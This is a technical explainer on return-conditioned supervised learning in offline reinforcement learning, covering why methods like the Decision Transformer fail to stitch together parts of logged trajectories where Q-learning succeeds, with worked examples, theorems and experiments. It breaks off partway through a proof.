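# Trajectory stitching failures in return-conditioned supervised learning

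## What is a return-conditioned policy, and what does it mean to stitch trajectories?

Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) trains a decision-making program on records of past behaviour. The program learns to predict the next action in a record from the current situation and how well the rest of the episode went. At test time, a user specifies a high score, and the program outputs the actions that accompanied high scores in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. RCSL methods are simple to train and do well on many standard tasks, but they often fail to combine the good first half of one record with the good second half of another. Researchers call this combination "trajectory stitching". Older methods based on dynamic programming can do it, at least in principle.

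### States, rewards and logged data

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn to choose actions that collect reward. Researchers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by its sets of states and actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

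A policy that runs from the start of an episode to its end leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards $\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T, r_T)$. The return is the sum of the rewards. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the part of that sum still to come:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Suppose each move in a maze gives a reward of −1, and a run reaches the exit after ten moves. The run's return is −10, and its return-to-go after four moves is −6.

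Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the agent acts, learns from the result, and acts again with the improved policy. In the offline setting, the agent learns from a fixed set of logged trajectories and has no further contact with the environment. Levine and colleagues note that new interaction is expensive in robotics and education, and can be dangerous in driving or healthcare, where large logs may already exist. The policy that produced the logs is called the behaviour policy. It is often unknown, and often a mixture of several policies of uneven quality.

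The simplest way to learn from such logs is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the logged action from the state. The network imitates the behaviour policy, including its mistakes.

### Adding the return as an input

RCSL changes behaviour cloning by one input. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training loss as the negative log-likelihood of each logged action, given the state and the return of the trajectory it came from. For $N$ logged trajectories of $H$ steps each, that is

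$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi\big(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t},\, g_i\big)$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ and $s_{i,t}$ are the action and state at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, and $g_i$ is that trajectory's return. Many implementations use the return-to-go instead of the full return, which is equivalent if the state includes the reward collected so far. The logged actions are the labels, as in any other supervised problem, and they stay fixed as the network trains. No term in the loss estimates how good an action is.

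At test time the policy runs in a loop:

1. The user sets a target return, for instance the score of an expert.
2. The policy takes the current state and the target and outputs an action.
3. The environment returns a reward and the next state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target and goes back to step 2, until the episode ends.

Subtracting each reward from the target keeps it comparable with the returns-to-go in the training data. An agent with a target of 10 that has just earned 3 should now behave like the logged agents that went on to earn 7 more. Negative rewards raise the target, and on LunarLander, a common task, they could raise it above any achievable return. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) therefore capped the target at an estimate of the best achievable return.

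The same paper gives a useful picture of what the policy is approximating. With a finite number of states and actions, and leaving aside the time limit that Srivastava and colleagues also include, the ideal policy is a ratio of counts:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\text{logged segments that start in } s \text{, begin with } a \text{ and earn } g}{\text{logged segments that start in } s \text{ and earn } g}$$

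So the policy works like a lookup in the records, with a neural network to fill the gaps between entries. From the first state in their four-state toy example, the policy returns action $a_1$ when the request is 2 points in one step. It returns $a_2$ for 1 point in one step, and $a_1$ again for 1 point in two steps, because $a_1$ earns 2 points and the next step loses 1.

Srivastava and colleagues called their method upside-down reinforcement learning because it takes the return as an input, whereas older methods predict it as an output. Kumar, Peng and Levine proposed nearly the same method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). Their central observation was that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to obtain a mediocre return, so every trajectory can be used for training. Both groups worked mainly online, collecting new episodes as the policy improved,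 and Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their method performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) distinguishes the methods by the command given to the policy: a return and a time limit for upside-down reinforcement learning, a return alone for reward-conditioned policies, and an empty command for behaviour cloning.

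### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, moved the idea to the offline setting and to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Chen and colleagues turned each trajectory into such a sequence, with three tokens per time step:

$$\tau = (\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T)$$

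The network receives only the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, where $K$ is the context length. A separate linear layer converts each kind of token (return-to-go, state, action) into a vector, though image states go through a convolutional encoder instead. The network then adds a learned vector for the time step to all three. A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens. The output at the position of state $s_t$ predicts $a_t$, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and the logged action for discrete actions, or the squared error for continuous ones. At test time, the program follows the loop above, but also appends each new return-to-go, state and action to the sequence and drops anything older than $K$ steps.

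Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that this still fits their loss, provided "state" means the whole history in the window. But a policy with context length 1 is Markovian, so its distribution over actions depends only on the current state and the target, while a Decision Transformer's also depends on how the agent reached that state.

Chen and colleagues found that a longer context helped a great deal on Atari games. When they cut it from 30 steps to 1, the score on Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On Pong, cutting it from 50 steps to 1 lowered the score from 106.1 to 2.5. They tentatively explained that the logs come from many policies, and the context lets the network identify which policy it is continuing. If so, a longer context could work against stitching, which requires switching partway from one logged policy's behaviour to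 another's.

### How Q-learning joins two paths

The older approach estimates values. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, which for Q-learning is the best available one. Levine and colleagues derive Q-learning from a consistency condition on the optimal Q-function: the value of an action must equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In its simplest form, with one table entry per state and action, the algorithm takes a logged transition $(s, a, r, s')$ and moves the entry toward that condition:

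$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Each update passes value from a state to its predecessor, so after many updates, a reward at the end of a long route has raised the values back to the beginning.

The update uses only one transition and the current table, whose values for $s'$ may have been learned from a completely different trajectory. For example, one recorded walk through a park starts at gate A, passes the fountain B and ends at a locked gate D, for a return of 0. Another starts at gate E, passes the same fountain and ends at the café C, for a return of 1, but no recorded walk goes from A to C.

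Every entry starts at 0, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 to keep the arithmetic short. Updating on the last step of the second walk raises the value of "at B, turn toward C" to 1. The next update is on the first step of the first walk, from A to B. The immediate reward is 0, but the best entry at B is now 1 (toward C, compared with 0 toward D), so the value of "at A, go to B" also becomes 1. A policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state therefore walks from A to B and turns toward C.

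This is called stitching, which means combining parts of different logged trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory contains. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets and test tasks, illustrates the term the same way, with logs that cover A to B and B to C and an agent that has to get from A to C.

Dynamic programming can stitch in principle, but errors in its value estimates can prevent this in practice. The maximum in the update runs over all actions, including ones that nobody ever tried in $s'$. A neural network estimates values for those actions too, and if an estimate is too high, the update propagates the error to earlier states just as it propagates real value. Fu and colleagues cite cases in which standard algorithms produced diverging Q-values on a fixed set of expert data. Offline versions of Q-learning therefore either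 keep the policy close to the logged actions or deliberately estimate values low. Much of RCSL's appeal was that it avoided this problem.

### Imitation, exploration and other neighbours

A policy that imitates good trajectories is easy to mistake for one that stitches. Chen and colleagues introduced a baseline, percentile behaviour cloning (%BC, or filtered behaviour cloning), that clones only the top X% of the data, ranked by episode return. In the park example, a filter that keeps the better half of the logs keeps the walk from E to the café and discards the only record of anyone leaving gate A. The cloned policy may be excellent from E, but it has no data on how to leave A.

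On the D4RL locomotion and reaching tasks, where data are plentiful, %BC with the best 10% came within two points of the Decision Transformer on average, on a scale where 100 is an expert. Chen and colleagues concluded that the Decision Transformer can home in on a particular subset of the data after training on all of it. This is a real ability, but it is the ability to select a good trajectory, and a high score on such tasks is weak evidence of anything more. Their Atari experiments used only 1% of the available data and came out differently. On Breakout the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 10% cloning 28.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to better generalisation from using all the trajectories, including poor ones. That goes beyond filtering, yet it need not involve joining any two of them. (They also note that choosing X properly requires test runs in the environment, so they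 treat %BC as a diagnostic and not as a realistic competitor.)

One experiment in the same paper looks closer to stitching. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks over a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal, and obtained shortest paths at test time. They described this as policy improvement without dynamic programming. But their procedure generated the largest plausible return anew at each node, whereas the standard method subtracts each reward from an initial target. The random walks may also well have contained some of the short routes in full. The experiment therefore does not show whether an ordinary target return would produce a good route when no logged walk contains the whole route.

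Stitching also differs from exploration, in which an agent tries actions whose results it does not know. In the park example, every step of the route from A to C is in the records, and only the combination is new. Fu and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that a stitching agent uses portions of existing trajectories "rather than relying on generalization outside of the dataset". The distinction is less clear when states are continuous, because two trajectories will almost never pass through exactly the same point, so any method has to treat nearby points as one crossing.

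Papers also use "stitching" more loosely than the definition suggests. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) describes it as a shift of the trajectory distribution toward thinly covered regions with higher returns, which would include some things that are not joins. *QHyer* (2026) uses the term for combining segments from different data-collection policies. In *ASTRO* (2025), stitching is a form of data augmentation in which a model generates new trajectories that bridge good segments and adds them to the dataset, so the segments are joined before any policy learns from them.

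### Logs that hold the pieces but not the whole

Stitching matters because useful logs, like those in the park example, often contain only parts of a solution. Fu and colleagues mention recordings of internet users and videos of cars, which are collected without a particular task in mind but contain segments useful for one. Some benchmarks recreate this situation deliberately. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated robot arm must put several kitchen objects into a specified arrangement, and the "mixed" dataset contains subtasks but no complete solution. In AntMaze, the most common test of stitching, a four-legged robot navigates a maze. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of tasks for language models, includes a maze dataset of about 1,200 trajectories, each confined to one of three sub-mazes, with 85% of the moves random and the rest from a suboptimal solver. None of these trajectories goes from the start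 to the goal, so no amount of filtering can help.

Complete runs quickly become rare as routes get longer, even when nobody removes them from the logs. If a good route has ten junctions and people turned the right way at each with probability one half, independently, then about half of those who reached any given junction took the correct turn there, but only about one log in a thousand contains all ten correct turns.

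## Why does conditioning on a high return fail to join the pieces?

A shortage of data explains part of the failure, since complete runs are rare on long routes. But RCSL can fail to stitch even with unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly, because of what the training loss makes the network learn.

### The ideal policy, by Bayes' rule

With unlimited data, the policy that minimises the RCSL loss is the ratio of counts from the previous section. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy, $P_\beta$ for probabilities in the data it generates, and $f(s)$ for the target return that the user supplies in state $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

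$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = P_\beta\big(a \mid s, f(s)\big) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta\big(f(s) \mid s, a\big)}{P_\beta\big(f(s) \mid s\big)}$$

The factor $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy took action $a$ in this state. The numerator is how often the target return followed that action, and the denominator is how often that return followed from this state regardless of the action.

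Suppose that logged agents at a junction turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and earned the target return after 10% of the left turns and 60% of the right turns. They then earned the target on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 of all visits. Conditioning on a high return improves on plain imitation here because the ideal policy turns right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6, three times as often as the logged agents did.

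But every term in the formula describes what the behaviour policy did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ is the behaviour policy's distribution of future returns after action $a$. If the agents who made an excellent turn usually blundered at the next junction, low returns follow that turn in the logs, and the formula gives it little weight when the target is high. The formula doesn't account for the much higher return a more competent agent could have earned from the same turn.

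Kumar and colleagues observed that a mediocre trajectory can be a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. However, its first step may also have been the start of a much better trajectory.

### Three states and two streams of data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the consequence with an example that has three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and episodes of at most two steps. The layout is the same as the park in the previous section, with one more choice at the start. State $s_0$ corresponds to gate A, $s_1$ to gate E and $s_2$ to the fountain. Only the logged agents' choices are random. The only reward is 1, for taking action $a_1$ at $s_2$.

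Two processes generated the logs. One always starts at $s_0$ and picks its first action with a fair coin. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, where this process always makes the mistake of taking $a_0$. The other process always starts at $s_1$, moves to $s_2$ and takes $a_1$ there, for a reward of 1. (The printed version of the example mixes up some state labels, so the one here follows its description.) The argument only needs action $a_0$ at $s_0$ to earn nothing, so let it end the episode. With 100 episodes from each process, the logs look like this:

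| Episodes | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $s_0$, take $a_0$, episode ends | none | 0 |
| 50 | $s_0$, take $a_1$, reach $s_2$ | $s_2$, take $a_0$ | 0 |
| 100 | $s_1$, take $a_1$, reach $s_2$ | $s_2$, take $a_1$ | 1 |

At test time the agent starts at $s_0$. Its best option is to take $a_1$ twice, for a return of 1. Both steps are in the logs, but no episode contains both.

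The first case is a Markovian policy, which sees only the current state and the target. The natural target is 1. None of the 100 episodes from $s_0$ earned 1, so the formula's numerator and denominator are both 0 and the policy is undefined. The only target with support at $s_0$ is 0. With that target, the formula gives each action a probability of one half, because both actions always led to a return of 0.

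The agent therefore reaches $s_2$ half the time. It has earned no reward so far, so subtracting past rewards from the target return leaves it at 0. In every logged visit to $s_2$ with a return of 0, the action was $a_0$, so the agent takes $a_0$ and receives a return of 0.

Ignoring the return would work better. Behaviour cloning on the current state takes $a_1$ at $s_0$ half the time and $a_1$ at $s_2$ in 100 of 150 cases, so it earns the reward in a third of episodes.

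A user who already understood the problem could set the target to 0 at $s_0$ and then raise it to 1 at $s_2$. This breaks the usual countdown, since the target rises without a negative reward. It fixes the second step because $a_1$ was the action taken in every logged visit to $s_2$ with a return of 1. The agent then succeeds whenever it reaches $s_2$, which is half the time. No choice of targets can do better, because the two actions at $s_0$ have identical records and the formula cannot make one more likely than the other.

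More logs from the same two processes would change none of these numbers. The failure occurs because the action at $s_2$ depends on where the episode began, as can easily happen when different people or programs produce the data. Suppose a single Markovian policy had produced all the logs, taking $a_1$ at $s_2$ two thirds of the time regardless of the starting point. Then a third of the episodes from $s_0$ would contain the complete route, and a target of 1 would succeed every time. With such a policy, a large enough dataset will contain every combination of logged steps, and the only difficulty is how rare the good combinations are.

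### Q-learning on the same logs

Q-learning solves the problem in two passes. Start from a table of zeros, with the same settings as in the park example, and go through the five distinct transitions in order:

| Logged transition | Value after pass 1 | Value after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, $a_0$, reward 0, end | 0 | 0 |
| $s_0$, $a_1$, reward 0, to $s_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $s_2$, $a_0$, reward 0, end | 0 | 0 |
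| $s_1$, $a_1$, reward 0, to $s_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $s_2$, $a_1$, reward 1, end | 1 | 1 |

In the first pass, only the last transition changes a value, because it is the only one with a reward. In the second pass, the update for $a_1$ at $s_0$ adds the immediate reward of 0 to the best value at $s_2$, which is now 1. A third pass changes nothing. An agent that picks the highest-valued action in each state takes $a_1$ at both $s_0$ and $s_2$ and earns the full reward.

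As in the park, the value at the crossing came from episodes that had started somewhere else. Action $a_1$ gets a higher value than $a_0$ at $s_0$ mainly because the update pools the episodes that pass through $s_2$; the maximum in the update matters little. If the update averaged over the logged actions at $s_2$ instead, the value of $s_2$ would be 2/3. The value of $a_1$ at $s_0$ would then also be 2/3, still well above the 0 for $a_0$.

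On longer routes it matters more whose future the values describe. Brandfonbrener (2023), in *Bridging the Gap from Supervised Learning to Control*, gives the example of a 15-by-15 grid with a reward in the top right corner. The behaviour policy moved at random 80% of the time and otherwise headed down and left, away from the reward. Its Q-function carried the signal from the corner less far, which harmed a method that improved the policy only once, using those values. A method that re-estimated the values after each of several improvements did much better. (The comparison depends on the data: when the behaviour policy leaned toward the corner instead, a single improvement gave the best policy.)

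### The label problem

The example contains two separate obstacles, and a Markovian policy faces only the label problem. RCSL labels each logged step with the return of the trajectory it came from. Taking $a_1$ at $s_0$ gets the label 0 because those agents erred afterwards, while Q-learning assigns the same step a value of 1. The label correctly records the return of one episode, but it is a poor measure of what return is possible after the step. Further training doesn't correct this, because it only makes the network fit the 0 more closely.

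*ACT*, a 2023 proposal for adding dynamic programming to the Decision Transformer, also attributes the missing stitching ability to the return-to-go, which is associated only with the current trajectory. The return-to-go also mixes the effects of the agent's choices with those of chance, so a lucky episode makes its actions look good. That is a separate defect, and the label problem remains even in an environment without randomness, as in the three-state example.

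Some fixes start from the difference between the return an agent got and the return it could have got. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) bases its method on an "in-distribution optimal return-to-go", the highest accumulated reward an RCSL method can achieve under the distribution of logged trajectories. Other methods relabel the logged returns with better estimates before training.

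### The history problem

A Decision Transformer also has the label problem, and its context window adds another. Suppose it receives the unusual targets that worked half the time for the Markovian policy, 0 at $s_0$ and 1 at $s_2$, and a lucky coin flip leads the agent to $s_2$. The Markovian policy's input is then "at $s_2$, target 1", which matches 100 logged episodes, all of which took $a_1$. The Decision Transformer's input is "started at $s_0$, took $a_1$, now at $s_2$, target 1". Fifty logged episodes have the same states and actions up to that point, but all of them then took $a_0$ and earned 0.

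Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the probability of $a_1$ at zero in this situation, though it is strictly undefined because no episode with that history ever earned 1. A trained network therefore has to extrapolate, and training does little to steer it toward $a_1$. In the logged visits to $s_2$, the action is always $a_0$ after $s_0$ and $a_1$ after $s_1$, so a Decision Transformer can reach the lowest possible loss there while ignoring the return. The Markovian policy has to use the return to fit the data, because the return is its only input that separates the two actions at $s_2$.

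The network can in effect identify from the history which process it is continuing. That may have helped on Atari, as Chen and colleagues suggested, but here it hinders stitching.

How badly the policy performs depends on how the network generalises. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a counterexample in a deterministic environment where the logs cover every action in every state. It assumes that a policy facing an unseen trajectory outputs a mixture of what it learned for logged trajectories that end in the same state. This assumption is fairly generous because it lets some information pass from one trajectory to another, but the Decision Transformer still cannot act optimally with probability 1.

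Stitching here requires both a corrected label and a one-step context. Correcting the label of $a_1$ at $s_0$ from 0 to 1 would make the Markovian policy, given a target of 1, take $a_1$ at both $s_0$ and $s_2$ and earn the reward every time. The Decision Transformer would also take $a_1$ at $s_0$, but it would then reach $s_2$ with a history that was always followed by $a_0$ in the training data. Shortening its context to one step without correcting the label would bring back the coin flip at $s_0$.

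### A test with neural networks

This analysis applies to ideal policies, but real networks produce an output even where the formula is undefined. Given a target of 1 at $s_0$, a network might choose its action by a coin flip, as the logged agents did. The usual subtraction of received rewards would then leave the target at 1, and a Markovian policy that reached $s_2$ would take the right action.

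Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested for this kind of lucky generalisation in a simulation where a point moves around a plane with a wall and earns reward only in a goal region. They built two datasets. In "stitch-easy", some trajectories begin in the test-time starting area and move up, and others begin on the left and move to the goal. An agent only has to copy the logged behaviour at the start, then switch to the goal-reaching behaviour when it encounters it. "Stitch-hard" adds trajectories that begin in the starting area and go right, which makes going right the most common action there.

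On stitch-easy, two kinds of RCSL policy performed very differently. RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), which uses a plain feedforward network without any history, did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods and better than filtered behaviour cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely, and kept moving to the top of the plane as the logged trajectories from that area had done. This difference is expected from the history problem. The start of stitch-easy has no misleading alternative, so a policy without memory can get through it despite poor labels.

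RvS also failed on stitch-hard, where it did no better than filtered cloning. The most common first move there was wrong, and conditioning on the target return did not correct it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the target return had not produced the join on stitch-easy either, because RvS had defaulted to the logged behaviour until it reached familiar successful paths. The failure on stitch-hard is the same label problem, except that most of the logged first moves are wrong instead of half.

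The comparison suggests that memory may matter but does not isolate its effect, because the two policies also differed in architecture and training length. The Decision Transformer trained for 100,000 steps, while RvS trained for 500,000. The Decision Transformer's context covered only 20 steps of a 400-step trajectory, so it lost the starting point early on. Presumably 20 steps of steady upward movement were enough to identify the type of trajectory, but the experiment tested only one context length, so this was not checked.

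TD3+BC also struggled on stitch-hard, even though it uses dynamic programming. It is a Q-learning-style method with a penalty for straying from the logged actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect a combination of instability and the penalty, which pulls the policy toward the misleading actions that make up most of the data.

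## What has been proved about when stitching is possible?

The three-state example shows that RCSL can fail to stitch, but one example is little evidence of how common the failure is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved the first general theorem on the subject, which shows that RCSL finds a near-optimal policy under three conditions. One of these conditions nearly rules out any need for stitching.

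### A guarantee with three conditions

In the theorem, episodes last at most $H$ steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $H$. $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$. As before, $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $f(s)$ the target return and $\pi_f$ the ideal RCSL policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume the following:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state $s_1$, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha_f$, so $P_\beta(g = f(s_1) \mid s_1) \geq \alpha_f$.
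- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by each reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. This is the ordinary countdown.

Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \leq \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right) H^2$$

The left side is the gap between the return the user asked for and the return the policy earns on average. For a well-chosen target, a corollary gives the same bound on the gap to the optimal policy, but with a 3 in place of the 2.

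The bound grows with the square of the episode length. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is unusual and that a tenth of the logged episodes earn the target. For episodes of 10 steps, the policy falls short by at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. For episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 120 points, which is uninformative because the maximum possible score is 100.

In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the policy earns exactly the return the user asks for. RCSL is then optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return from each starting state and the logs cover that return.

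To see why, suppose the target is 10 and at least one logged trajectory from $s_1$ earned 10. The ideal policy chooses only first actions that began such a trajectory. If the chosen action gives a reward of 3, the target becomes 7, and the agent is in a state from which some logged trajectory went on to earn 7. So the data again contain an action whose label matches the target. The same holds at every later step until the target reaches 0 and the agent has collected all 10.

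The argument allows the agent to switch between logged trajectories. If two trajectories cross at a state where both had 7 points left to earn, the agent may arrive on one and leave on the other. The resulting route may not be in the logged data, so in a narrow sense the policy has stitched. But the route still earns 10, which a logged trajectory had already earned from the same start. In a deterministic environment, a policy that meets the conditions can therefore never beat the best logged trajectory from its starting state. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* makes the same point, and its method exceeds this limit by giving up consistency.

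When the logs cover the optimal return from a starting state, they already contain a complete optimal trajectory from that state. In a deterministic environment, an agent could replay that trajectory's actions. RCSL may still be useful there, because a network can generalise to starting states that are missing from the logs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that deterministic environments with random starting states still include many interesting robotics problems. But the guarantee doesn't extend to cases where the logs contain the best route only in pieces, spread across different trajectories. In the three-state example, the coverage of a return of 1 from $s_0$ is zero, so the theorem does not apply.

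The user must also know the best achievable return from each starting state. With a lower target, the policy earns only that lower return, and the data doesn't cover a higher one. Taken literally, the theorem also excludes continuous rewards, because the probability of any exact return is then usually zero.

### When outcomes are partly random

The near-determinism condition matters because even a little randomness can greatly reduce the return that RCSL achieves. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the ideal RCSL policy always chooses the second action, because only that action ever earns 1, and so it averages a return of 0.01.

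A target of 0.99 would fix this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another that no target can fix. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99, and the bad action does so with probability 0.01. The logged agents took the good action only 1% of the time. Good actions that returned 1 therefore make up 0.01 × 0.99 of the logs, and bad actions that returned 1 make up 0.99 × 0.01. These fractions are equal, so with a target of 1 the policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.99. The only other return in the logs is 0, and a target of 0 does worse.

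*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how conditioning on a high return generally favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail, not necessarily those with a high average return. Q-learning averages over outcomes and has no such bias.

Later theory is somewhat more favourable to RCSL in this respect. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, analysed a version of the method in which the agent repeatedly trains and then collects new trajectories with the updated policy. They proved that it converges to an optimal policy in deterministic environments and, partly under further conditions, that it stays near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some random environments, however, an arbitrarily small change in the transition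 probabilities can make the policy's success rate change abruptly.

This is compatible with the coin-flip example, where the logged agents took the good action with the same small probability that chance intervened. If their behaviour stays fixed while the randomness shrinks, lucky bad choices become rare and the policy moves toward the good action. The analysis by Štrupl and colleagues covers finite environments and does not account for limited data or approximation error. It is also of little use for fixed logs, because each new round of collection can supply combinations that the old logs lacked, whereas an offline Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round.

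### Good returns that almost never occur

In a deterministic environment, the bound is zero for any positive coverage, even if only one logged trajectory in a billion earned the return. This holds only with unlimited data. When the number of trajectories $N$ is finite, the guarantee weakens as coverage falls.

For this case Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a further bound, which requires the target to have coverage of at least $\alpha_f$ in every state and not only at the start. Leaving out some constants and the error from an imperfect network, the learned policy falls short of the ideal one by an amount proportional to

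$$\frac{C_f H^2}{\alpha_f N^{1/4}}$$

where $C_f$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the logged agents did. If the coverage halves, it takes 16 times as many trajectories to keep the bound where it was. This is an upper limit on the error and may be pessimistic. But the coverage can itself be exponentially small in the length of the episode, even when nothing is random except the logged agents' choices.

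Their example has a starting state with two routes, and the logged agents choose between them with a fair coin:

- On the good route, one action pays 1 point and leaves the agent where it can take the same action again. The logged agents take it with probability 0.1.
- On the poor route, the repeatable action pays 0.5, and the logged agents take it with probability 0.5.

On either route, the other action ends the rewards. The best plan is to take the good route and repeat the rewarded action until time runs out.

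To earn 4 points on the good route, a logged agent has to pick the rewarded action 4 times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On the poor route it has to pick the rewarded action 8 times in a row, but at even odds, so the probability is 1 in 256. (Both figures leave out the step that ends the streak.) Most logged agents that earned 4 points therefore took the poor route, and a policy with a target of 4 will usually take it too. The same is true of every whole-number target from 1 to $H/2$.

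The policy is more likely to take the good route than the poor one only when the target return is above $H/2$, because the poor route cannot yield a return that high. A logged trajectory has such a return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, which is one in ten billion for a 20-step episode.

Q-learning needs far less. The important step, taking the paying action on the good route, appears in about 5% of logged episodes, so a hundred episodes will almost certainly include it. The action leads back to the same state, so each pass of updates adds another point to its value. After as many passes as the episode has steps, the value reflects a streak that no logged agent ever came close to. (This works because the rules do not change over time and one table entry can serve every step. With a separate entry for each time step, Q-learning would lose the advantage, since late visits to the good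 route are about as rare as high returns.)

Theorists compare the two requirements more generally by calculating how many times more often the policy they want to learn produces a given state-action pair than the logged agents did, in the worst case. They can calculate the same ratio for whole trajectories. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the ratio for pairs is never larger than the ratio for trajectories and can be exponentially smaller, because every trajectory that passes through a pair counts toward that pair. RCSL tends to face the larger requirement because its labels describe whole trajectories.

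Filtered behaviour cloning has the same weakness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived nearly identical bounds for it, except that it learns from only the fraction $\rho$ of the logs that the filter keeps. Matching the optimal policy may require an exponentially small $\rho$. RCSL can avoid this loss of data if what the network learns from low-return trajectories carries over to high returns, but the theory gives no reason to expect RCSL to stitch better than filtered behaviour cloning.

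### The ring of fire

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of coverage with neural networks in their point-mass simulation. The goal was a region in the centre of the plane, and the data came from a random walk with a drift toward the top right. They used the same behaviour under three reward functions, which changes how often high returns occur without changing where the logged agent went:

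| Reward | Inside the goal | Elsewhere | High returns in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of fire | 1 | −1 in a ring around the goal, 0 beyond it | rarest |
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | rare |
| Dense | 1 | falls gradually with distance from the goal | most common |

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal and ends with a negative return. The logs may contain enough data to locate the goal exactly but hardly any trajectories with a positive return.

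Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer learned to achieve a positive return with the ring of fire. They also struggled with the sparse reward, though less, because any trajectory with a positive return must at least have visited the goal. They did well with the dense reward, but not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the more stable dynamic programming methods. TD3+BC could be unstable here because the logs did not cover the whole plane.

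The results are in the direction the theory predicts, and a badly chosen target is unlikely to explain the failure, because the Decision Transformer was given six target returns from 0 to 300. The experiment does not test the exponential rate, which would require varying episode length. The dense reward makes high returns more common, but it also makes each return carry more information about where the agent went, since even a trajectory that misses the goal scores higher for passing close to it. The experiment can't show which of these changes helped more.

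### Two problems with the same training data

Lack of coverage explains why the guarantee fails to apply, but it doesn't rule out stitching by a better method of training on the same labels. For policies with a context length of 1, *Free from Bellman Completeness* proves that no such method works on every problem. For any Markovian RCSL method, there is a deterministic problem, with logs that cover every action in every state, on which the method's return is at least 0.5 below optimal.

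The proof uses two problems that require different behaviour but produce identical training data. The shortest version has one state, two steps and two actions, L and R. In problem A, R gives a reward of 1 on the first step and L gives 1 on the second. In problem B, L gives 1 on both steps. All other choices give 0. The best return is 2 in both problems, reached by R then L in A and by L then L in B.

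Two logged trajectories are available for each problem:

| Problem | Actions | Rewards | First training example | Second training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L, L | 0, 1 | return-to-go 1, action L | return-to-go 1, action L |
| A | R, R | 1, 0 | return-to-go 1, action R | return-to-go 0, action R |
| B | L, R | 1, 0 | return-to-go 1, action L | return-to-go 0, action R |
| B | R, L | 0, 1 | return-to-go 1, action R | return-to-go 1, action L |

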